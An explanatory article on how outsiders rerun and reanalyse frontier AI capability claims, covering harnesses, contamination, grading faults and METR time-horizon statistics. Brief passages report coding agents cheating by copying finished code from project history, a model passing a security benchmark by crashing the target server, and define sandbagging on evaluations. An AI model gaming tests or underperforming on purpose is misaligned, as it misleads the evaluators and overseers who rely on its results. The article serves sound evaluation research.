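# Independent replications of frontier AI capability claims and how much they should count

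## What a capability claim is and what it means to replicate one

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a particular task, either at a stated success rate or at least once. Examples are "this model solves 60% of the problems on a standard programming test" and "this model found a proof". Replication is any outside attempt to confirm, test or extend such a claim. Companies use capability claims to choose software, and governments use them to prepare for risks such as AI-assisted hacking, so it matters whether anyone besides the claimant has checked them.

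A full capability claim includes conditions that don't fit in a headline. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, states every condition of one of its own claims. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate holds for AISI's testing set-up, for tasks like those in its suite, and for a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The 16 minutes is the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed at a chosen rate. That rate is usually 50%, but AISI uses a stricter 80% here.

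Most capability claims come from the companies that build the models, which publish them in launch posts and in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compiled scores for 34 models from ten laboratories and noted that such scores are mostly self-reported and that independent verification lags by weeks to months. According to a position paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), developers' documents typically give scores, summaries or selected examples, but not enough information for an outsider to rerun the evaluation.

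Specialist evaluators make claims too. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software work. Epoch AI, a research group, runs some benchmarks itself and collects results on others. AISI has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, but it writes in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it at first shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

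The replicators are a more mixed group of hobbyists, academics, small non-profits and start-ups with products to sell. An organisation can both make claims and replicate them. AISI, for example, makes claims about hacking ability, and it has also used METR's results to calculate how fast software time horizons double (about every 4.2 months since late 2024). It compared that with its own figure for cybersecurity (4.7 months, before two newer models exceeded the trend).

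### Benchmarks, harnesses and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming ability, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives a real bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Automated tests, which the model never sees, then run on the changed code. Some failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

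A language model by itself only produces text. To edit files or run programs, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, formats its messages and runs it in a loop until the task is done or the budget runs out. Scores depend heavily on the harness. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, which did better in all 72 runs than it had without a harness. A capability claim is therefore best read as a claim about a model and its harness together.

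A human baseline is the measured time or score of people doing the same task as the AI. Good baselines are expensive. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cybersecurity tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six tasks that last eight hours or more. Those six tasks largely determine the time horizons of the strongest models, so errors in the human times carry over into those time horizons.

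What outsiders can do depends on whether a model is open-weight or closed. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, whereas a closed model is available only through its owner's service or a partner's. Even an open-weight model may not behave identically everywhere. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores, partly because some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers.

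### Five kinds of replication

Outsiders test capability claims in five ways, which differ mostly in what they require.

| Kind | What the replicator does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the same model on the same test to see whether the published score comes out again | The model, the test, a comparable harness and money for computing |
| Reanalysis | Applies new statistics to data that the original authors released | The data; no model runs |
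| Extension | Applies a published method to new tasks or models | A method described in enough detail, new tasks, model access and often people to time |
| Substitution test | Gives a different, usually cheaper, model the problem that a frontier model solved | The problem and access to the other model |
| Output check | Verifies the finished product, such as a proof or a program | Only the output, and the skill or software to judge it |

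Reruns range from one person's project to studies that test many published scores. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, matched OpenAI's scores for an open-weight model after writing a harness that suited it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) used a single harness to test 66 published scores, reproduced 44 and exceeded 17. Reanalysis uses existing scores and requires no new model runs. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) works from a frozen copy of a public leaderboard, and its code lets a reader recompute the results with one command. Amin used published scores to show that programming and science results tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.72).

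The five kinds of replication also test different things. A rerun that reproduces the published score confirms the score, but the test may still be a poor measure of the ability it is named for. An extension gives better evidence on that point because it shows whether the result holds on tasks the original authors did not choose. Substitution tests, such as those that outsiders ran in 2026 on problems from the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, check whether the original success required a frontier model, not whether it happened. An output check can be the most conclusive of the five about a single output, but it doesn't show how many failed attempts came before that output.

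### Once, or at a stated rate

One checked success is enough to show that a model did a task once, but testing a claim that it succeeds at rate *p* requires repeated, counted trials.

AISI's tests on two simulated corporate networks, which it calls cyber ranges, illustrate both claims that a model can do a task and claims about how often it succeeds. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, and one completion would have been enough to prove it possible. On the other range, "The Last Ones", the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is more reliable on this task, because the 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates overlap widely: about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5.

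A system that rarely succeeds at a task will probably succeed at least once if it gets enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that succeeds one time in twenty has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. Readers therefore can't infer much about reliability from an impressive demonstration unless the developer also reports the number of tries. A few failures can mislead too. A system with a true success rate of 25% will fail three times running in 42% of cases, and ten times running in about 6%. If a hobbyist tries a prompt three times and fails each time, that is only weak evidence against a claim that the model sometimes succeeds.

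A rate also applies to a particular set of tasks. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a model that scores 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions should score about the same on further questions from that set, but real work is not drawn from it.

### Elicitation, and what a failure is worth

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, harness and computing budget. In guidelines from March 2024, METR asked evaluators, at a minimum, to fine-tune a model (train it further) to follow instructions and use tools, to let it reason step by step before answering, and to give it a command line and the best harness available.

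Because this work is needed, successes are stronger evidence than failures. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A success shows that the ability exists, but a failure may show only that the prompt, the harness or the budget was inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) had called this a commonplace.

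GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in a benchmark of software flaws. Google's Project Naptime then ran the same model in a better harness, where it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

Budget has the same effect on newer systems. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests that raised the number of tokens a model could use on each task. One recent model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks went from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. AISI thinks "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Long tasks use the most tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first.

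Some failures have more mundane causes. Anthropic found that a momentary spike in memory use can make the test machine shut down a run that would otherwise have succeeded. *ReCUBE* (2026), a programming benchmark, left one open-weight model out of its main agent results because the standard harness produced about 25 formatting errors per task. A model may also be sandbagging, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) defines as performing below its capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

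Failures still count as evidence. Elicitation can run into diminishing returns. METR (2024) measured a gain of 26 percentage points on its agent tasks from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4, and only 8 more, not statistically significant, from its own improvements to the agent, though it still expected substantial headroom. AISI found that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A failure after scores have levelled off is better evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failure while scores are still rising. Barnett and Thiergart would answer that evaluators have no principled way to know when elicitation is complete. They are right that this rules out proof, but failures can still provide evidence of varying strength, which can be expressed as a likelihood ratio (how many times more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it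 is false).

How much a failed replication counts also depends on the claim it is meant to contradict. Suppose a laboratory reports 60% with a named harness and budget, and an outsider with the same harness and budget gets 30% over many trials. That result counts directly against the published number, regardless of what better elicitation might achieve, but it is weak evidence that AI cannot do the task.

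Academic papers often test specific models but state their conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts phrase their conclusions in terms of "AI" in general. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun the studies, so it doesn't show how many findings would change with a current model and a proper harness.

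### When a success misleads

The rule that a success proves the ability has exceptions. The best known is contamination, the presence of test material or its solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. It found that one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. The material need not be an exact copy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials, paraphrases and translations among the ways it gets in. It is hard to say how much contamination inflates scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that the gains are partly shallow but not illusory.

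A model with tools can also find the answer during the test. Superconductor, a company that benchmarks coding agents, saw evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 runs with Grok 4.5. In some, agents found the finished feature in the project's history and copied it. Four of the five published scores that *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* could not reach were on SWE-bench Pro, whose public test environments leak later code history. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now give runs with cheating a score of zero.

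Hints in the prompt are easier to miss. If a tester picks out twenty lines of code and asks a model what is wrong with them, a correct answer is a real success, but it does not support a claim about the different task of finding a flaw somewhere in a million lines.

Faulty grading can also distort results. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs from one internal benchmark, the model had passed by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Grading errors produce false failures as well. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a specific function name that its description never mentioned. *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of the 89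 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, agents' scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed.

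## Rerunning a published benchmark score

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and reported that they solved 60.7% and 62.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, respectively. The larger model scores 26% on the public SWE-bench leaderboard. Although open weights should have made OpenAI's scores easy to check, as of March 2026 Mavrin knew of no one outside the company who had reproduced the smaller model's scores on tests that use tools.

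The harness was the obstacle to rerunning the score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the coding tool only as a terminal "similar to the Codex CLI", OpenAI's command-line coding agent. It also warns that the models perform best only in "harmony", the message format OpenAI used to train them. SWE-bench compares language models in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness with a bash command line and no special tools.

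### How Mavrin rebuilt the harness

Mavrin began with the leaderboard's logs for gpt-oss-120b. The model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. Mavrin interpreted these calls as behavior learned in training rather than hallucination, and reasoned that calls to other missing tools would also appear in the logs.

To find these tools, Mavrin took 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, gave them to the model without defining any tools, and recorded what it tried to call. The most common attempts were a tool for running commands (4.8%), one for listing a project's files (3.4%) and apply_patch (1.2%). Mavrin also asked the model to list its tools. The model named more than 170, most of them invented, so Mavrin kept only the tools it had both described and called unprompted. A file-deleting tool appeared in 8.8% of the descriptions but never in a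 call, so Mavrin dropped it.

In the last step, Mavrin defined the surviving tools and checked whether the model used them. On prompts that asked it to explore a project, calls to the file-listing tool rose from 29% to 99%. Mavrin then modified mini-SWE-agent to read and write the harmony format directly, whereas other software converts it to a more common format. Scores with the new harness were very close to OpenAI's.

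| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin | Mavrin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest) with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together, so these scores don't show how much each contributed. The rerun also covered only the smaller model. Mavrin attributes the larger model's 36-point gap to the same kind of mismatch, which is plausible but untested. On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a benchmarking company, gpt-oss-120b scores 33.6% in mini-SWE-agent, which also suggests that the minimal harness greatly lowers this model's score. But that score is 7.6 points above the public leaderboard's figure for the same model in a harness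 of the same name, a larger difference than chance would usually produce.

### How much a match proves

A benchmark score is an estimate with sampling error. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 60.4% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.604 × 0.396/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the interval is plus or minus 4.3 points. Mavrin got almost the same range by bootstrapping, which measures how much the score varies when the results are redrawn at random many times.

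The high-effort match therefore can't exclude a real gap of about four points in either direction. Agreement to within 0.3 and 0.1 points is partly luck, since repeat runs of the same harness would normally vary by more than that. OpenAI's figure has a margin of error too. If it came from a single run, and the two runs were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be about 6 points. The true margin is probably smaller because both runs used nearly the same tasks, but calculating it requires task-by-task results, and the model card gives only totals. A four-point gap would matter because, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), papers report shifts of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances.

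The rerun is much stronger evidence against the low leaderboard figure, because sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 26% and 60%.

More runs narrow the interval. By the same formula, a margin of one point at this score would take about 9,200 attempts, or more than 18 passes through the benchmark. Repeated runs reduce the noise on these 500 tasks, which is what checking a published score requires, but they don't show how the model would do on different tasks.

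Small differences in the task set also affect the score. OpenAI used the 477 of the 500 tasks that it had validated on its own systems, while Mavrin reports running all 500. Including the 23 missing tasks would lower OpenAI's 60.7% to 57.9% if gpt-oss-20b failed them all, and raise it to 62.5% if it solved them all. The real effect is probably far smaller. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it leaves out 16 tasks, typically because their tests need network access or their software versions clash. Leaving those out would have moved GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

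The AIME result is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The 2025 contest had 30 problems, and 91.7% of 30 is 27.5, so the score must be an average over several attempts at each problem. A score from a single attempt at each would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Adjusting the harness until the numbers agree

A replicator who knows the published score can keep changing the harness until they reproduce it. Epoch AI says that outsiders who run open models through hosting companies ordinarily do something similar, experimenting at length to reproduce known scores before they trust a set-up. Much of this is legitimate debugging, but people stop looking for mistakes once the score matches, so two errors that cancel each other out can survive.

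Mavrin's method limits the risk of tuning the harness to match a published score. Mavrin chose tools based on which ones the model called, not on benchmark scores, and the same harness matched OpenAI's scores at two effort levels and on a mathematics test. A harness tuned to match one of these scores would not necessarily match the other two. Still, Mavrin doesn't report how many full benchmark runs came before the final ones. Reporting that number would help, as would finalizing the harness before looking at any score.

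The retries are a more specific concern. At high effort, the model's reasoning often overflowed its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Mavrin reran those attempts until the model produced a final answer. This gave the model another try where it would otherwise have failed, though it didn't select for correct answers, because overflow triggered the reruns.

Suppose a share *q* of attempts overflows, and finished attempts succeed at rate *s*. If overflows count as failures, the score is (1 − *q*)*s*. If the tester retries them until they finish, the score is roughly *s*. With *s* at 60.4% and one attempt in ten overflowing, the stricter rule would give 54.4%. Mavrin doesn't give the overflow rate, and OpenAI's model card doesn't explain how the company handled overflows, so nobody outside can tell whether the two scores followed the same rule. The medium-effort match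 is better evidence because Mavrin used these retries only at high effort. (The harness also let the model retry a malformed tool call up to ten times, at either setting.)

### When an outside score comes out far lower

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, tested both gpt-oss models on ten benchmarks and got very different results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the smaller model scored 69% and the larger one 66%. OpenAI had published scores of 85.3% for the smaller model and 90.0% for the larger at high effort, and 80.4% and 85.9% even at low effort. Bi and colleagues took the reversed ranking as a sign that the larger model's design or training was inefficient.

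Their settings offer a simpler explanation. They capped answers at 2,000 tokens, with adjustments for some tasks, and the gpt-oss models' answers averaged only about 200. These models reached their published scores by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on AIME, and Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs over 32,000 to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. MMLU questions need less reasoning, but answers of 200 tokens suggest that the models did little of it.

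Other settings differed from OpenAI's. For factual tasks, Bi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1, whereas OpenAI recommends 1. They also penalized repeated words, and they don't mention the harmony format or reasoning level in their main text. Any of these settings could have lowered the scores. A tight output limit could also reverse the ranking if it cut off the larger model more often. Only reruns that changed one setting at a time would show which ones mattered.

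Other results in the same study also look unreliable. Llama 4 Scout scored 99% on MMLU but 0% on HumanEval, a programming test. Bi and colleagues suspect that a safety filter blocked its answers. For gpt-oss-120b on HumanEval, they report 71% in their summary table and 87% in their text. The table averages their own results with published ones, so readers can't work out their own results from it.

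Bi and colleagues used a test designed for two models answering the same questions and found the differences statistically significant. This means only that the differences would probably persist if they repeated the test in the same way. MMLU has thousands of questions, so its sampling error is tiny, but a large sample doesn't correct for a poor set-up. The study is reasonable evidence of how these models perform in a generic configuration, but weak evidence against OpenAI's scores because its elicitation was poor.

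A benchmark score can depend on the rule used to extract a label from a model's reply. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) examines this rule in a suite of financial tests. When a reply mentions two of the permitted labels, the suite's own code picks whichever comes first in its list of options, while the widely used software it derives from picks whichever comes first in the reply. On identical outputs, switching between these rules changed accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. On one test, the switch moved four of seven models from below to above the score for always guessing the most common answer.

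### Closed models

Outsiders who rerun simple question-and-answer tests mostly get the scores that developers publish. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for eight leading models released up to 2025, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could miss a modest exaggeration of any one model's score. The eight results together are more reassuring, because the published score was higher for six models and lower for two, and the average excess was only about 0.7 points.

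Tests of agents, in which the model works through many steps with tools, are harder to repeat because scores depend heavily on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. On another leaderboard, changing the harness moved a single model's score by as much as 48 points.

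A model does not always score highest in its developer's own harness. Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 at 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a third company's harness.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, by a group at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, reports the largest rerun of closed models in 2026. The group ran each model five times on every test and counted a published score as reproduced if it fell inside the group's 95% interval. Of the 66 published scores, 44 fell inside the interval, 17 fell below it because the group scored higher, and 5 fell above it. The group counted every crash and infrastructure fault as a failure, so lenient retries did not inflate its scores.

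If the group's harness had only matched the developers' harnesses, chance would have put only a few published scores outside the intervals. Seventeen better results suggest that the group's harness was better, or that it suited these benchmarks. The group adapted it to each family of models. For example, a suggestion to make 50 or more tool calls helped Claude models but led Gemini and Grok models to make empty calls until they reached the number, so the group gave those models a vaguer instruction. The group did no tuning for particular tasks and used the same basic loop on all four benchmarks, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole result. Still, the 44 results support the claim that published scores can be reproduced more strongly than the 17 support the claim that developers understate their models.

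Conditions outside the harness also affected scores. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing the time and memory limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10%, so the group compared each published figure with runs under the same limits. On SWE-bench Pro, which accounted for four of the five misses, access to the leaked code history can raise a score by up to 6.9%. If the developers' runs had that access, the lower outside scores may be more accurate.

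The harness also greatly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in its standard harness and 99.9% in one supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The model still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with the reasoning setting turned off.

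Both of Astra's results are genuine, but they measure different things. News reports, including TNW's own, misleadingly compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like score for Astra was 62.7%, still a very large gain. OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it, including the new model's hallucination rate, which it lowered from 4.2% to 2% and later restored. Anyone planning to rerun a launch claim should first save a dated copy of the post.

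Evaluators have responded to harness effects in two ways. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one harness for every model, which makes the models easier to compare. Other evaluators use the strongest available product, which better shows what AI can currently do. Either approach properly checks a developer's score only if the developer used the same harness, which is one reason researchers press developers to disclose their harnesses.

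### When the outsider has a different model

A rerun can also fail to reproduce a score because the released model differs from the one originally tested. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models scored less than 2%. When o3 was released the following April, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested it and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, treated the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks more closely.

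OpenAI had attached a condition to its claim. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing while answering. The 25% was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing than the one OpenAI sold, and OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. Differences in the test set-up may also have contributed. Many readers had taken the claim to mean that customers would get a model that scored 25% in an ordinary test. Epoch AI's result shows that they did not, but it doesn't show that the December figure was false.

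OpenAI commissioned and funded the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI was not a complete outsider. Epoch AI explains this arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* and admits that it had not communicated it clearly enough. Epoch AI then published a much lower score than OpenAI had, which is some evidence of independence. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the original FrontierMath as "old" beside a second version, so an exact rerun of the 2025 test would now need the old problem set.

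By 2026, a service could switch models in the middle of a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when several organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, the service refused some of their prompts and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A score from such a test measures the service that customers get, but it can't confirm or refute a claim about Fable 5 itself.

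### Copied scores and inherited faults

Developers could do some of this checking themselves by rerunning the rival models in their comparison tables, but most don't. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 eligible ones. Only 8 reran the rival models under one set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, but it can put scores from different harnesses side by side, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

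Two language models coded every report for this survey, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each supporting quotation existed, but no person has checked the coding, so the exact counts may be off by a few. The sample excludes models without a linked paper, which are the least documented, so reruns may be even rarer among open-weight models in general.

An exact rerun of a benchmark also reproduces any flaws in the test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing SWE-bench Verified solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

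Reruns also inherit contamination. The audit that led OpenAI to stop using SWE-bench Verified found serious defects in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If those defects always caused correct solutions to fail, a model that hadn't seen the answers could not score above about 84%. By September 2026, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.4% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model can pass some of the defective tasks by luck or by guessing what the tests require, so these scores don't prove that the models had seen the answers. But it is hard to tell how much of the roughly 13 points above 84% comes from programming ability rather than contamination, and rerunning the benchmark would not resolve this.

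## Reanalysing an evaluator's published data

METR publishes the code behind its time horizons and a record of which AI models passed which tasks, so outsiders can check its statistics without running a model. Several have done so since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR has since enlarged its task set, which raised its estimate of recent growth to about tenfold a year. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that METR's chart of time horizons helped start campaigns to slow AI development.

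### How METR turns passes and failures into a time horizon

METR's 2026 task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with no valid measured time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

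METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, so the probability is 50%. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

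The same curve gives the 80% horizon. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so β(log *h* − log *t*) must equal log 4. Solving for *t* gives *h*(1/4)^(1/β). In a research note from March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, and its figures imply a slope of about 0.6. That makes the 80% horizon 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.9, it would be 154 minutes.

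For a strong model, much of the curve lies beyond the data. The Opus 4.6 curve predicts 37% success on 30-hour tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than that to show where the model's success drops towards zero. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the strongest models have nearly exhausted the task set.

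A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably pass some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if attempts were independent. Repeating attempts therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

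### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) pointed out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most because the horizons of the best 2025 models fell within it. If a model passes half of such tasks and each task counts as one observation, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/14), or 13 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 26 points either way.

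Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none at the six tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though it passed more than half of its attempts at the one- to two-hour tasks.

METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, so a company could train its model on similar ones. The post contained no accusation that any company had done this to improve its position on the chart. Companies want their models to have those skills anyway, and because METR's tasks come from the areas where developers train hardest, progress on them may be faster than elsewhere.

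The post also argued that METR's choice of curve made an exponential trend almost inevitable. Its author had reproduced the trend using only each model's overall pass rate, the task lengths and a fixed slope. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the S-shaped curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. Another reader used local regression, which assumes no overall shape, and got a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The post's author then largely accepted that the choice of curve didn't matter.

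The METR employee attributed the trend to two other facts: the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time, and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Small differences in score can therefore become large differences in time horizon. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% overall and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon. Twice the horizon does not necessarily mean twice the practical capability, and the conversion from score to horizon depends largely on the human times assigned to the tasks.

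### Is growth exponential or faster?

METR first calculates a horizon for each AI model and then draws a trend through the horizons. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, combined these steps in one Bayesian model. Moss used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same answers. In Moss's version, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random amount, because two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

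Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which is close to METR's estimate for recent models. This independently designed analysis could have revealed a major error in METR's trend but did not, although both analyses used the same tasks and human times.

The forecasts were much less certain. Moss fitted four growth curves, which matched the existing data about equally well but gave different dates for a one-month time horizon.

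| How ability grows in Moss's model | Average predicted date of a one-month horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| In a straight line, so that horizons grow exponentially | September 2028 |
| Quadratically, so that growth accelerates | November 2027 |
| By a power law, which can bend either way | January 2028 |
| Towards a ceiling | Almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic averages for a 125-year horizon are more than two and a half years apart. METR staff replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 might narrow the choice. Moss added the older results, but the four curves still fitted about equally well. This is compatible with METR's finding that an exponential fits the period from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend, because METR tested the exponential against different alternatives. The data support rapid past growth, but they don't show whether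 growth will accelerate or level off.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They trained their two statistical models on some task families and tested them on others. Both predicted success better than METR's curve on all 12 measures, and most of the gain came from older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

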